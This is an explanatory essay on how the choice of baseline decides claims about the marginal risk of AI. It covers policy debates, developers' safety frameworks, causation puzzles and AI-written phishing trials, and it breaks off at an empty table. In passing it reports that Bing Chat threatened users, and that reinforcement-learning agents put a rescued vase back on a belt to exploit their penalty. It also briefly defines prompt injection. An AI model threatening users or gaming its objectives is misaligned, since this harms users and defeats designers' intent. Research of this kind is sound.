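# Choosing the baseline when arguing that AI adds new risk

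## What a baseline is and how it can decide an argument about risk

A baseline is the situation someone compares a system with to judge how much risk the system adds. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot, the baseline might be a world that has search engines but no chatbots, a criminal who writes scam emails by hand, or the previous year's model. AI developers make such comparisons when deciding whether to release a model, and lawmakers do so when deciding whether it needs new rules. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it adds risk if they use different baselines.

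When someone complains that a chatbot tells people dangerous things, the usual reply is that a search engine does too. Both can be true, because the complaint is about what the chatbot gives out and the reply is about what people could get if it did not exist. Anyone with the transcripts can check the complaint, but checking the reply requires finding out what the same people would have found by searching, how long it would have taken them, and whether they would have got as far.

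The exchange has already reached a court. In May 2026 a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reported that she blames the chatbot for giving advice on how to carry out the attack. OpenAI's spokesman answered that ChatGPT had given factual responses with information available from public sources on the internet, and had not encouraged harm. That answer bears on whether the chatbot made a difference, but not on her claim that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know when the police might need to investigate. A company's duty to act on conversations with its own product does not depend on what a library or search engine contains.

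### Absolute risk, marginal risk, ratios and differences

Absolute risk is the total chance and size of a harm, whatever its causes. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given system and the risk under a stated baseline. If R₁ stands for the risk with the system and R₀ for the baseline risk, there are two standard ways to compare them:

- risk difference = R₁ − R₀
- risk ratio = R₁ ÷ R₀

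Marginal risk is a risk difference with its baseline named. Leave the baseline out and the number has no meaning.

The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions of the same change. Suppose a system doubles each person's yearly chance of some harm in a country of ten million people. If the chance was one in a million, the country has ten more victims a year. If it was one in ten, the country has a million more. A change with a smaller ratio can even add more victims. Raising the one-in-ten risk by a tenth gives a ratio of only 1.1 but adds 100,000 victims a year, while a tenfold rise in the one-in-a-million risk adds 90.

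The ratio between two groups can be useful when a laboratory study produces success rates far above those in ordinary life, because it may carry over to the outside world better than the difference does, though this is not guaranteed. For a harm that nobody has yet caused, the baseline risk may be close to zero, in which case the ratio is huge or undefined and only the difference is usable.

A marginal risk of zero leaves the absolute risk unchanged. If one person in ten already falls victim to some fraud each year, one in ten still will after the release of a chatbot that adds no risk. Marginal risk can also be negative, when a system helps defenders more than attackers.

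### Three terms, of which studies usually measure one

For harms that people cause on purpose, one identity shows what a full comparison has to include:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

It is a plain version of a standard formula in risk analysis. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of the events that start a harmful sequence, times the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, times the size of the harm. For attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They first estimate every term for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask how AI changes each one.

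All three terms matter. In an invented example, a fraudster sends 1,000 emails by hand, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the expected harm is $50,000. If a language model writes equally convincing emails and lets the same fraudster send 20,000, the expected harm rises to $1 million. A trial comparing the two kinds of email would correctly find no difference in how convincing they are, but it would not measure the increase in volume. Because the terms multiply, modest increases also compound. A 50% rise in each of the three makes the expected harm about 3.4 times as large.

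The average success rate can fall while harm grows. Suppose 1,000 skilled attempts succeed 2% of the time, which makes 20 successes. A new tool then brings in 9,000 attempts by beginners, who succeed 0.5% of the time and add 45 more. The average success rate has dropped from 2% to 0.65%, but the number of victims has more than tripled, from 20 to 65.

Baseline studies usually measure only the middle term. Researchers can give two groups the same task with different tools and count who succeeds, but they cannot easily observe how many people will take up fraud next year because it has become cheaper. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate all the terms for nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of the nine, the modeled total risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than in the baseline without AI.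 The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none of them was the main cause.

These figures are estimates rather than counts of real attacks. Nine security experts judged one of the scenarios, and language models standing in for experts supplied figures at scale. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, so they disagreed most about the terms that a trial leaves out.

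Most of the disputed comparisons concern a success rate. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to hand over access or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one target. Researchers compare how often people fall for messages written by AI and by humans. Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system do something its user did not ask for. People often liken it to tricking an employee. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the baseline tools; trials of uplift in biology have mostly used internet search as the baseline. Persuasion researchers measure how far a message or conversation moves people's views, and compare AI with human persuaders.

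### How marginal risk entered AI policy

Regulators compared new systems with old ones long before AI. Under a principle of European transport regulation called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (roughly "overall at least as good"), a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a parallel with AI but warns that mature industries make such judgements against a stable baseline, while AI organisations have no shared one.

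In AI policy, the term "marginal risk" spread through a debate about open foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. By late 2023, some policy proposals would have restricted such releases. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) identified the critical question as how much risk open models add relative to either closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, or older technologies such as search engines.

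Two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the question into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws, and sexual images of real people altered without their consent.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered intimate images |
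| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do it, and how | Lone hackers, small groups, states | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
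| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of success with an open model | Easy images of specific people, with real victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Models run on a phone, so only distribution offers a point of control |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay open to misuse |

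They judged the marginal risk low for the software flaws and considerable for the images. Their first judgment was about the models of early 2024, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Murray's team estimated a higher cyber risk at the end of 2025, but this does not directly refute that judgment, because the team used a baseline without AI and did not single out open models.

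Kapoor and Bommasani's group then checked earlier research against the six steps. They considered seven kinds of misuse that people had raised about open models: spear phishing, voice-cloning scams, disinformation, cyberattacks, biological weapons, intimate images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. They assessed one study for each and found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven. A researcher might show, for instance, that a language model can write a convincing scam email, but not check whether spam filters would stop it or whether a closed model would have written it just as readily. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but does not on its own establish that open models add risk. They also acknowledged that their procedure does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers that someone has already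 thought of.

The word "marginal" has caused confusion from the start, because in ordinary English a marginal risk is a small one. Readers have had to be told that the paper uses the word for risk added relative to a baseline, whether large or small. The paper can therefore find "considerable marginal risk" from intimate images without contradicting itself.

The US government took up the idea the same year. An executive order had called for a report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The report's *Background* chapter defines marginal risks as those that widely available weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. To count, a risk had to meet three conditions: it had to be greater for open models than for closed ones; it had to be greater than the risk from search engines, other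 technology without AI, or smaller models; and it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already in circulation.

This filter excludes any danger that open and closed models share equally, however large it is. That made sense for NTIA, which was deciding whether to single out open models for restriction. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open one. A reader who treats its list of marginal risks as a complete list of AI's dangers will miss even the largest shared ones.

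### Who has to supply the evidence

If marginal risk is the right quantity, someone has to measure it, and policymakers need a rule to follow until then. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It proposed that the government monitor the risks and act if they crossed set thresholds.

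In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. This position has a good deal of merit. Decades of policy already apply to every computer system, including AI. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in Casado's judgement, minimal effects on the threat landscape. Badly aimed rules can also do damage, as with the attempt to put backdoors into encryption, which Casado cites and which might have weakened the security it was supposed to serve.

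A few months earlier, a group of academics had made a more guarded case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, since major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. But they also wanted more transparency from developers and a system of early warnings.

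Casado has an obvious stake in the matter and has acknowledged it. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that a venture capitalist has a bias and should have a voice in the debate without driving it. His definition of marginal risk is a more serious problem. He uses the term for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, while Kapoor's group uses it for any additional risk over the baseline. A twentyfold increase in ordinary email fraud would be a large marginal risk on their definition but might be none at all on his, because fraud is an old crime with laws against it. People who agree to "focus on marginal risk" may therefore still disagree about which risks count.

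*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest reply. It quotes Casado's rule and argues that following it would delay the evidence it requires. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, so a policy of waiting for measurements will systematically neglect the ones that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. The paper adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research before anyone acted.

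The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Early warnings about tobacco and climate change proved right, and GPT-2 is a case that suits Casado, but examples picked to support one side don't show how often early warnings prove right. An industry can also be right to ask for evidence even if it profits from delay.

In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence and, if the fears prove unfounded, the burden is mainly paperwork. Some may object that disclosure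 will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if disclosure persuaded policymakers that such regulation was needed.

The two camps therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that weak evidence counts against imposing a ban or a licensing scheme now. They disagree about how much of a burden disclosure is and whether evidence can arrive in time. NTIA's own analysis favours Casper's side on timing. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after the weights have been released and can't be recalled.

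California followed a similar pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for rules based on empirical evidence. He then convened a group of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms. The successor bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. It mostly regulates process. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents.

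The statute also contains a baseline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The argument that a search engine provides the same information therefore has legal force in California, within limits. The exclusion covers information, but whether it also covers a model that gathers scattered facts, fits them to one user's situation and corrects that user's mistakes depends on how a court interprets "substantially similar form".

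## The main kinds of baseline and the question each answers

California's lawmakers compared a model's output with sources other than foundation models. A developer could compare the same output with competing models already on the market and might reach the opposite conclusion. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) call these two options pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, often fixed at a past year. A post-AI baseline is a world that already contains the riskiest AI models now available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards, and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

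*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Developers also compare a new model's risk with that of today's world without the model, or with a projected trend.

### One invented model against every baseline

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and testers measure what share of beginners can complete a dangerous task within a month. With the model's help, 30% succeed. The testers compare this with six baselines. All the figures are invented.

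| Baseline | Success rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools available in 2023 | 5% | +25 points | 6.0 | Large |
| Everything available today except this model | 28% | +2 points | 1.07 | Small |
| The best competing model | 30% | 0 | 1.0 | None |
| The developer's previous model | 24% | +6 points | 1.25 | Moderate |
| An expert human coach | 45% | −15 points | 0.67 | Negative |
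| This year's forecast from the past trend | 33% | −3 points | 0.91 | Negative |

The second and third rows differ because some beginners, left without the new model, would settle for something weaker than its best competitor.

### A past date, the present day and a competitor

A baseline set at a fixed past date is useful to a legislator who wants to know how much AI as a whole has raised a risk. Because the date doesn't change, anyone can add up the effects of successive releases. But this baseline is a poor guide to how much one developer can reduce the risk. In the example, withholding the model would lower the success rate by 2 points and leave the other 23 points.

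A baseline fixed at a past date also mixes the effects of AI with those of everything else that has changed since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that threats evolve partly for reasons unrelated to AI. If better laboratory kits alone had raised the beginners' success rate from 5% to 9% since 2023, the comparison would wrongly attribute those 4 percentage points to AI. A researcher can avoid this error and still use a pre-AI baseline by giving the control group (the participants who get only the baseline tools) everything available today except AI.

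Today's world without this model is the comparison a developer needs when deciding on a release, because it shows what withholding the model would change. Its weakness is that it assumes everything else stays the same. If competitors would respond to the release by rushing out their own models, the 2 points leave out part of the effect. There is also the problem of risk creep, where ten developers each add 2 points and none of them sees a large increase.

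A comparison with a competitor's model shows a customer or regulator which of the two products gives more dangerous help. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors. Some of these frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

This baseline misleads when two risks add up instead of replacing each other. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and offers the analogy of a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second, equally careless laboratory opens and accidents at the two are independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic rises from 1% to 1.99%. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first,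 so it cannot be excused by a correct calculation of marginal risk.

The existence of an equally dangerous model excuses a new one only if the new model's harm would replace the existing harm instead of adding to it. That can be true of misuse, because a criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from another. It is much less plausible for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model, so a second such model adds victims even if the first is just as bad.

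### The previous model, human performance and trends

A developer can easily compare a model with its predecessor, because it has both and can run the same tests on them. Engineers can use the result to see which safety analyses they need to redo. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. But any mistake in the earlier analysis carries over into the comparison. If nobody ever showed that the predecessor's 24% was tolerable, knowing that the invented model adds 6 points doesn't show that its 30% is tolerable.

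An organisation that plans to replace people with an AI system needs a human baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an organisation in which two people score each application and a third steps in if their scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. Nobody knows whether the past scores were right, so the errors of the current system and the proposed one can't be counted. *MARIA* proposes comparing the two systems on things evaluators can observe, such as whether each gives the same answer when someone rewords the application.

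Using an existing process as the baseline for marginal risk means assuming that the risk of that process is tolerable. If a model replaced human reviewers and copied their biases exactly, for example, its marginal risk would be zero. People rarely measure the risk of the existing process, and usually accept it because nothing has gone badly wrong or because nobody has found a better one.

Researchers also vary in how well they measure human performance. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for robust comparisons between people and models, including those behind claims of "super-human" performance.

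The choice of human coach can reverse the result. The expert coach got 45% of beginners through the task, so the model, at 30%, looked 15 points safer. If the testers had hired a poor coach who got 20% through, the same model would have looked 10 points more dangerous. Success rates also leave out how many more people a model can help than a coach can.

A projected trend shows people who plan ahead whether progress is faster than they had prepared for. Anthropic uses one to judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. It looks for double the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In its illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A doubled rate would fit two such years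 into one, an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a similar threshold, which is met when a whole generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Another year of ninefold growth counts as no acceleration against a baseline like Anthropic's. That is the right answer for someone asking whether the pace has changed, but the models at the end of that year may still be far more dangerous than those at the start.

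### An absolute limit

An absolute limit needs no baseline. If a regulator decides that no more than 10% of beginners should be able to complete the dangerous task, the model's 30% is three times the limit, whichever baseline in the table the developer chooses.

Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because such events are rare, depend on context and have left little evidence. But researchers can sometimes compare the risks from two systems without knowing the absolute risk from either.

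An absolute limit also doesn't show who can solve the problem. Other tools already let 28% of beginners succeed, so if this developer withheld its model, the success rate would still be nearly three times the limit. The developer needs the marginal figure to see how little it can do alone. The danger would still be too great, and the public needs the absolute figure to see that. Anthropic now commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own marginal contribution may be limited.

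### How developers word their baselines

Developers have chosen different baselines for similar dangers. Williams and colleagues collected the Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind passages below. The other two passages come from the developers' own documents.

| Developer | Wording | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | A fixed date, for novel chemical and biological weapons |
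| OpenAI, April 2025 | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | A fixed date, for known chemical and biological threats |
| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | The world without this model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "currently available tools and information" | Today's tools, including models with open weights |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Today's tools, such as internet search |
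| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Other developers' models, for levels of security |

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the world of 2023 as an example of the baseline for this comparison. For known weapons, the policy refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but gives no date or other baseline.

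The two-year gap between OpenAI's date and Anthropic's matters because ChatGPT came out during it, in late 2022. Anthropic's baseline, unlike OpenAI's, includes the best chatbots of 2023, so whatever they could already do does not count as added risk. OpenAI's date may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

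Amazon's wording could mean either kind of baseline. If "existing tools" means search engines and textbooks, the baseline is pre-AI. If the term includes other companies' models, as Williams and colleagues think it might, the baseline is post-AI.

"Net new" also has two meanings. OpenAI makes it a condition for tracking a dangerous capability most closely, and defines a net new outcome as one that people cannot achieve without frontier AI (the most capable models), using only existing tools such as those of 2021. Meta's framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source of its criteria, counts other frontier models among the existing tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If a competitor's model already lets beginners make a weapon, a second model with the same ability still creates a net new risk by OpenAI's definition, but not by Meta's.

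### When two models would each suffice

Meta's highest risk category, "critical", depends on whether a model is "uniquely enabling", which Meta explains as being an essential controlling factor in an outcome. A model is critical if a threat scenario would not occur without it. If two companies have released equally capable models and an attacker could use either to carry out the scenario, removing one would still leave the attacker with the other. Neither model is uniquely enabling, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them.

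The result also depends on timing. Such a model is critical if Meta finishes it first, but not if Meta waits until a competitor has released an equivalent. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies its test, so Meta may have a way to handle this.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of pre-emption. On a simple counterfactual account of harm, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) discusses the standard case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock smashes it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, but if it were a person, the simple account would imply that she did next to no harm.

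Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Strictly, this is overdetermination, because neither shot takes effect before the other. The simple account fails in the same way, because neither gunman left the victim worse off.

One reply is to follow what actually happened. In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis traced a cause to its effect through a chain of events, each of which depended on the one before. This handles many cases of pre-emption, though Lewis later revised the theory because it handled cases like Suzy's poorly, where Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks. On this view, the AI model an attacker actually used contributed to the attack, whatever else was available. A court can use this approach after an attack, but it is less useful to a company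 before a release, when nobody knows which model an attacker will choose.

Parfit's own reply was to judge acts together. The two gunmen jointly harm the victim, because the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. Parfit limited the responsible group to the smallest one of which this is true, which excludes bystanders. We can judge models together in the same way. In the invented example, removing the new model lowers the success rate by only 2 points, but removing both it and its equally capable competitor might lower the rate by as much as 25, if nothing else on the market is nearly as good. The joint figure doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility.

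Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) gives a more precise legal test, which treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. But in any pair of mines, both exposures are needed for the pair to be enough, so each mine is a cause on Wright's test. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar liability when several models contribute to one person's injury.

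Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that no account of harm does everything philosophers want from it, and that moral theory should do without the concept. A defender of the simple account can instead accept that neither gunman did harm but say both acted wrongly for another reason, such as trying to kill.

These replies mostly concern responsibility. Meta's test is easier to defend as a prediction, because withholding one model will not prevent an attack if the attacker has a perfect substitute. But if a company uses the test to decide which models are too dangerous to release, a group of equally dangerous models can all stay out of the critical category, because each is a substitute for the others.

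### Baselines for the side effects of AI agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers in this field have had to define baselines precisely enough for a computer to calculate. A designer who rewards an agent only for crossing a room quickly may find that it breaks a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

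total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent has acted, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried three baselines in small simulated worlds. They scored the agents from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

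The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With two of the three ways of measuring deviation from the baseline (d), the agent took the dish off the belt, because the penalty counted an eaten dish as an irreversible change from the start. That agent scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

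The inaction baseline is the world if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. In that world the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

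The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It passed both tests, but Krakovna and colleagues saw a problem with it. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent's actions are then compared with a crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

A second problem led to a change of mind in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The paper gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent may be penalized for this when it opens the door, but by the next step the broken vase has become the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning.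 Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. They found no satisfactory baseline that allows good ways of undoing an effect, such as closing the door, and prevents bad ones, such as returning the vase.

None of these papers discusses the release of AI models, so any parallel is an inference. The starting state resembles a fixed past date, because under either one a system can be blamed for changes it did not cause. Inaction resembles the world without the developer's models, and stepwise inaction resembles a comparison with the developer's previous release. The open door problem has a parallel in that last comparison, because once a model has made some fraud easier, the extra fraud is part of the next model's baseline, so the developer can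 leave the problem alone without adding marginal risk. The returned vase fits less well, because the penalties in these experiments can punish even a good change, whereas an improvement counts as negative marginal risk.

The researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent whatever happens by default. The default may be terrible, but they don't count its bad outcomes as the agent's side effects, because the agent did not cause them. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe course of action, and object that doing nothing isn't safe for an agent already driving on a highway. The same ambiguity can arise when a developer reports that its model adds no risk to today's world. The developer has used today's world as a default, but a reader may take the claim to mean that today's world is safe.

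## Human-written phishing as the baseline for AI-written phishing

Without AI, a fraudster might send the same generic email to a million people or carefully write one for a particular group, such as the students at a university. Either can serve as the human baseline for AI-written phishing, and the choice greatly changes how much risk AI appears to add. One small trial compared AI-written emails with both kinds.

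### One trial with two human baselines

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 volunteers recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing, or that the researchers would record who clicked the link, which led to a harmless survey. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

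| Group | Email | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Text from ordinary spam, mentioning a seminar | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human expert | One invitation to join a research project, sent to the whole group | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, written after an automated web search about them | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human help | The same, with researchers free to correct the search or the text | 14 of 25 (56%) |

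The counts follow from the more exact percentages in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026).

The AI's email was clicked 4.5 times as often as the control email, a difference of 42 percentage points, but only as often as the expert's email. The 2024 abstract gives both results in one sentence, describing the AI as on par with human experts and 350% better than the control group.

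With about 25 people in each group, neither comparison is precise. The gap between the AI and the control is wide enough to be clear anyway, but the AI's apparent tie with the expert could hide a large difference. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with the AI's true click rate being anywhere from 28 percentage points below the expert's to 27 points above it. The researchers chose a sample size that would detect a large effect. Ruling out a gap of even ten points would have required roughly 400 people per group.

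A formatting error may also have contributed to the tie. It expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those versions clicked (8 of 11), compared with 38% of the others (5 of 13). These numbers are too small to show that the error helped, but without it the AI emails might have got more clicks than the expert ones.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of having a machine write the email. The AI emails drew on each person's recent projects, interests and collaborators, whereas the expert's email relied only on the fact that everyone in the group was at a university. In the survey afterwards, about 40% of the answers from the two AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. Much of the 42-point gap probably comes from tailoring and well-known persuasion techniques,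 which people can use too. No group in the trial received emails from an expert who had researched each recipient.

The generic email is still the right baseline for estimating what an attacker gains by switching from bulk to tailored email. Suppose a fraudster used to send bulk spam because research by hand took too long, and AI now makes tailored emails quick to produce. That fraudster has moved from something like the first row of the table to something like the third. An intelligence service that already employed skilled writers has moved from the second row to the third and gets no more clicks than before. The ratio of 4.5 is a reasonable first estimate of the fraudster's gain, but it doesn't measure how much better AI writes than people do.

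### How the larger ratio spread

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gave click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for "standard attempts" (Microsoft, 2025). It did not mention the size of the trial or that human experts had also reached 54%. A note citing the 2024 paper follows a different claim two sentences later. Most of the figures in the report come from Microsoft's own customers and investigations, so a reader could easily mistake these two for field data. A Microsoft summary document then listed the 54% and the "4.5× increase" under the heading "Speed", although click rates do not measure speed.

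Others who repeated the figures treated the control group as representing humans in general. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* completed its headline with "than human ones". A 2025 threat report by the security company CrowdStrike also spread the two numbers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (2025) attributes the 12% to "human-generated attempts". Tech Newsday's *CrowdStrike's 2025 Global Threat Outlook* uses the phrase "human-written lures", although it tells readers that the numbers come from a single study. These labels may be literally true, since a person probably wrote the original spam. But the people who made a real effort in this trial did as well as the AI, and anyone who sees only these two numbers will instead conclude that AI far outperforms people at phishing.

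The numbers were still in use in 2026. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reported them from Kaseya, which sells email security, with the 12% now described as the rate for "standard malicious messages". In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) referred to a "450% increase in click-through rates", but going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%, and a 450% increase would have taken the rate to 66%.

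Sources with a commercial interest do not always make this mistake. Brightside's *AI Phishing Attacks* (2025), a vendor's blog post, gave the number of participants and explained that the AI emails had performed as well as human-written ones.

### AI against professional red teams

Phishing emails written by a red team, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, make a much stronger baseline than spam. In a 2023 test by IBM, as SecurityWeek reported, 14% of recipients clicked on the human-written email and 11% on the AI-written one. But IBM needed only five prompts and five minutes to produce the AI email, while the red team usually takes about 16 hours.

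Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has run the longest series of such tests. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reported that AI's performance relative to elite human teams had improved by 55% in two years. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gave the underlying rates at which users fell for the emails.

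| | March 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
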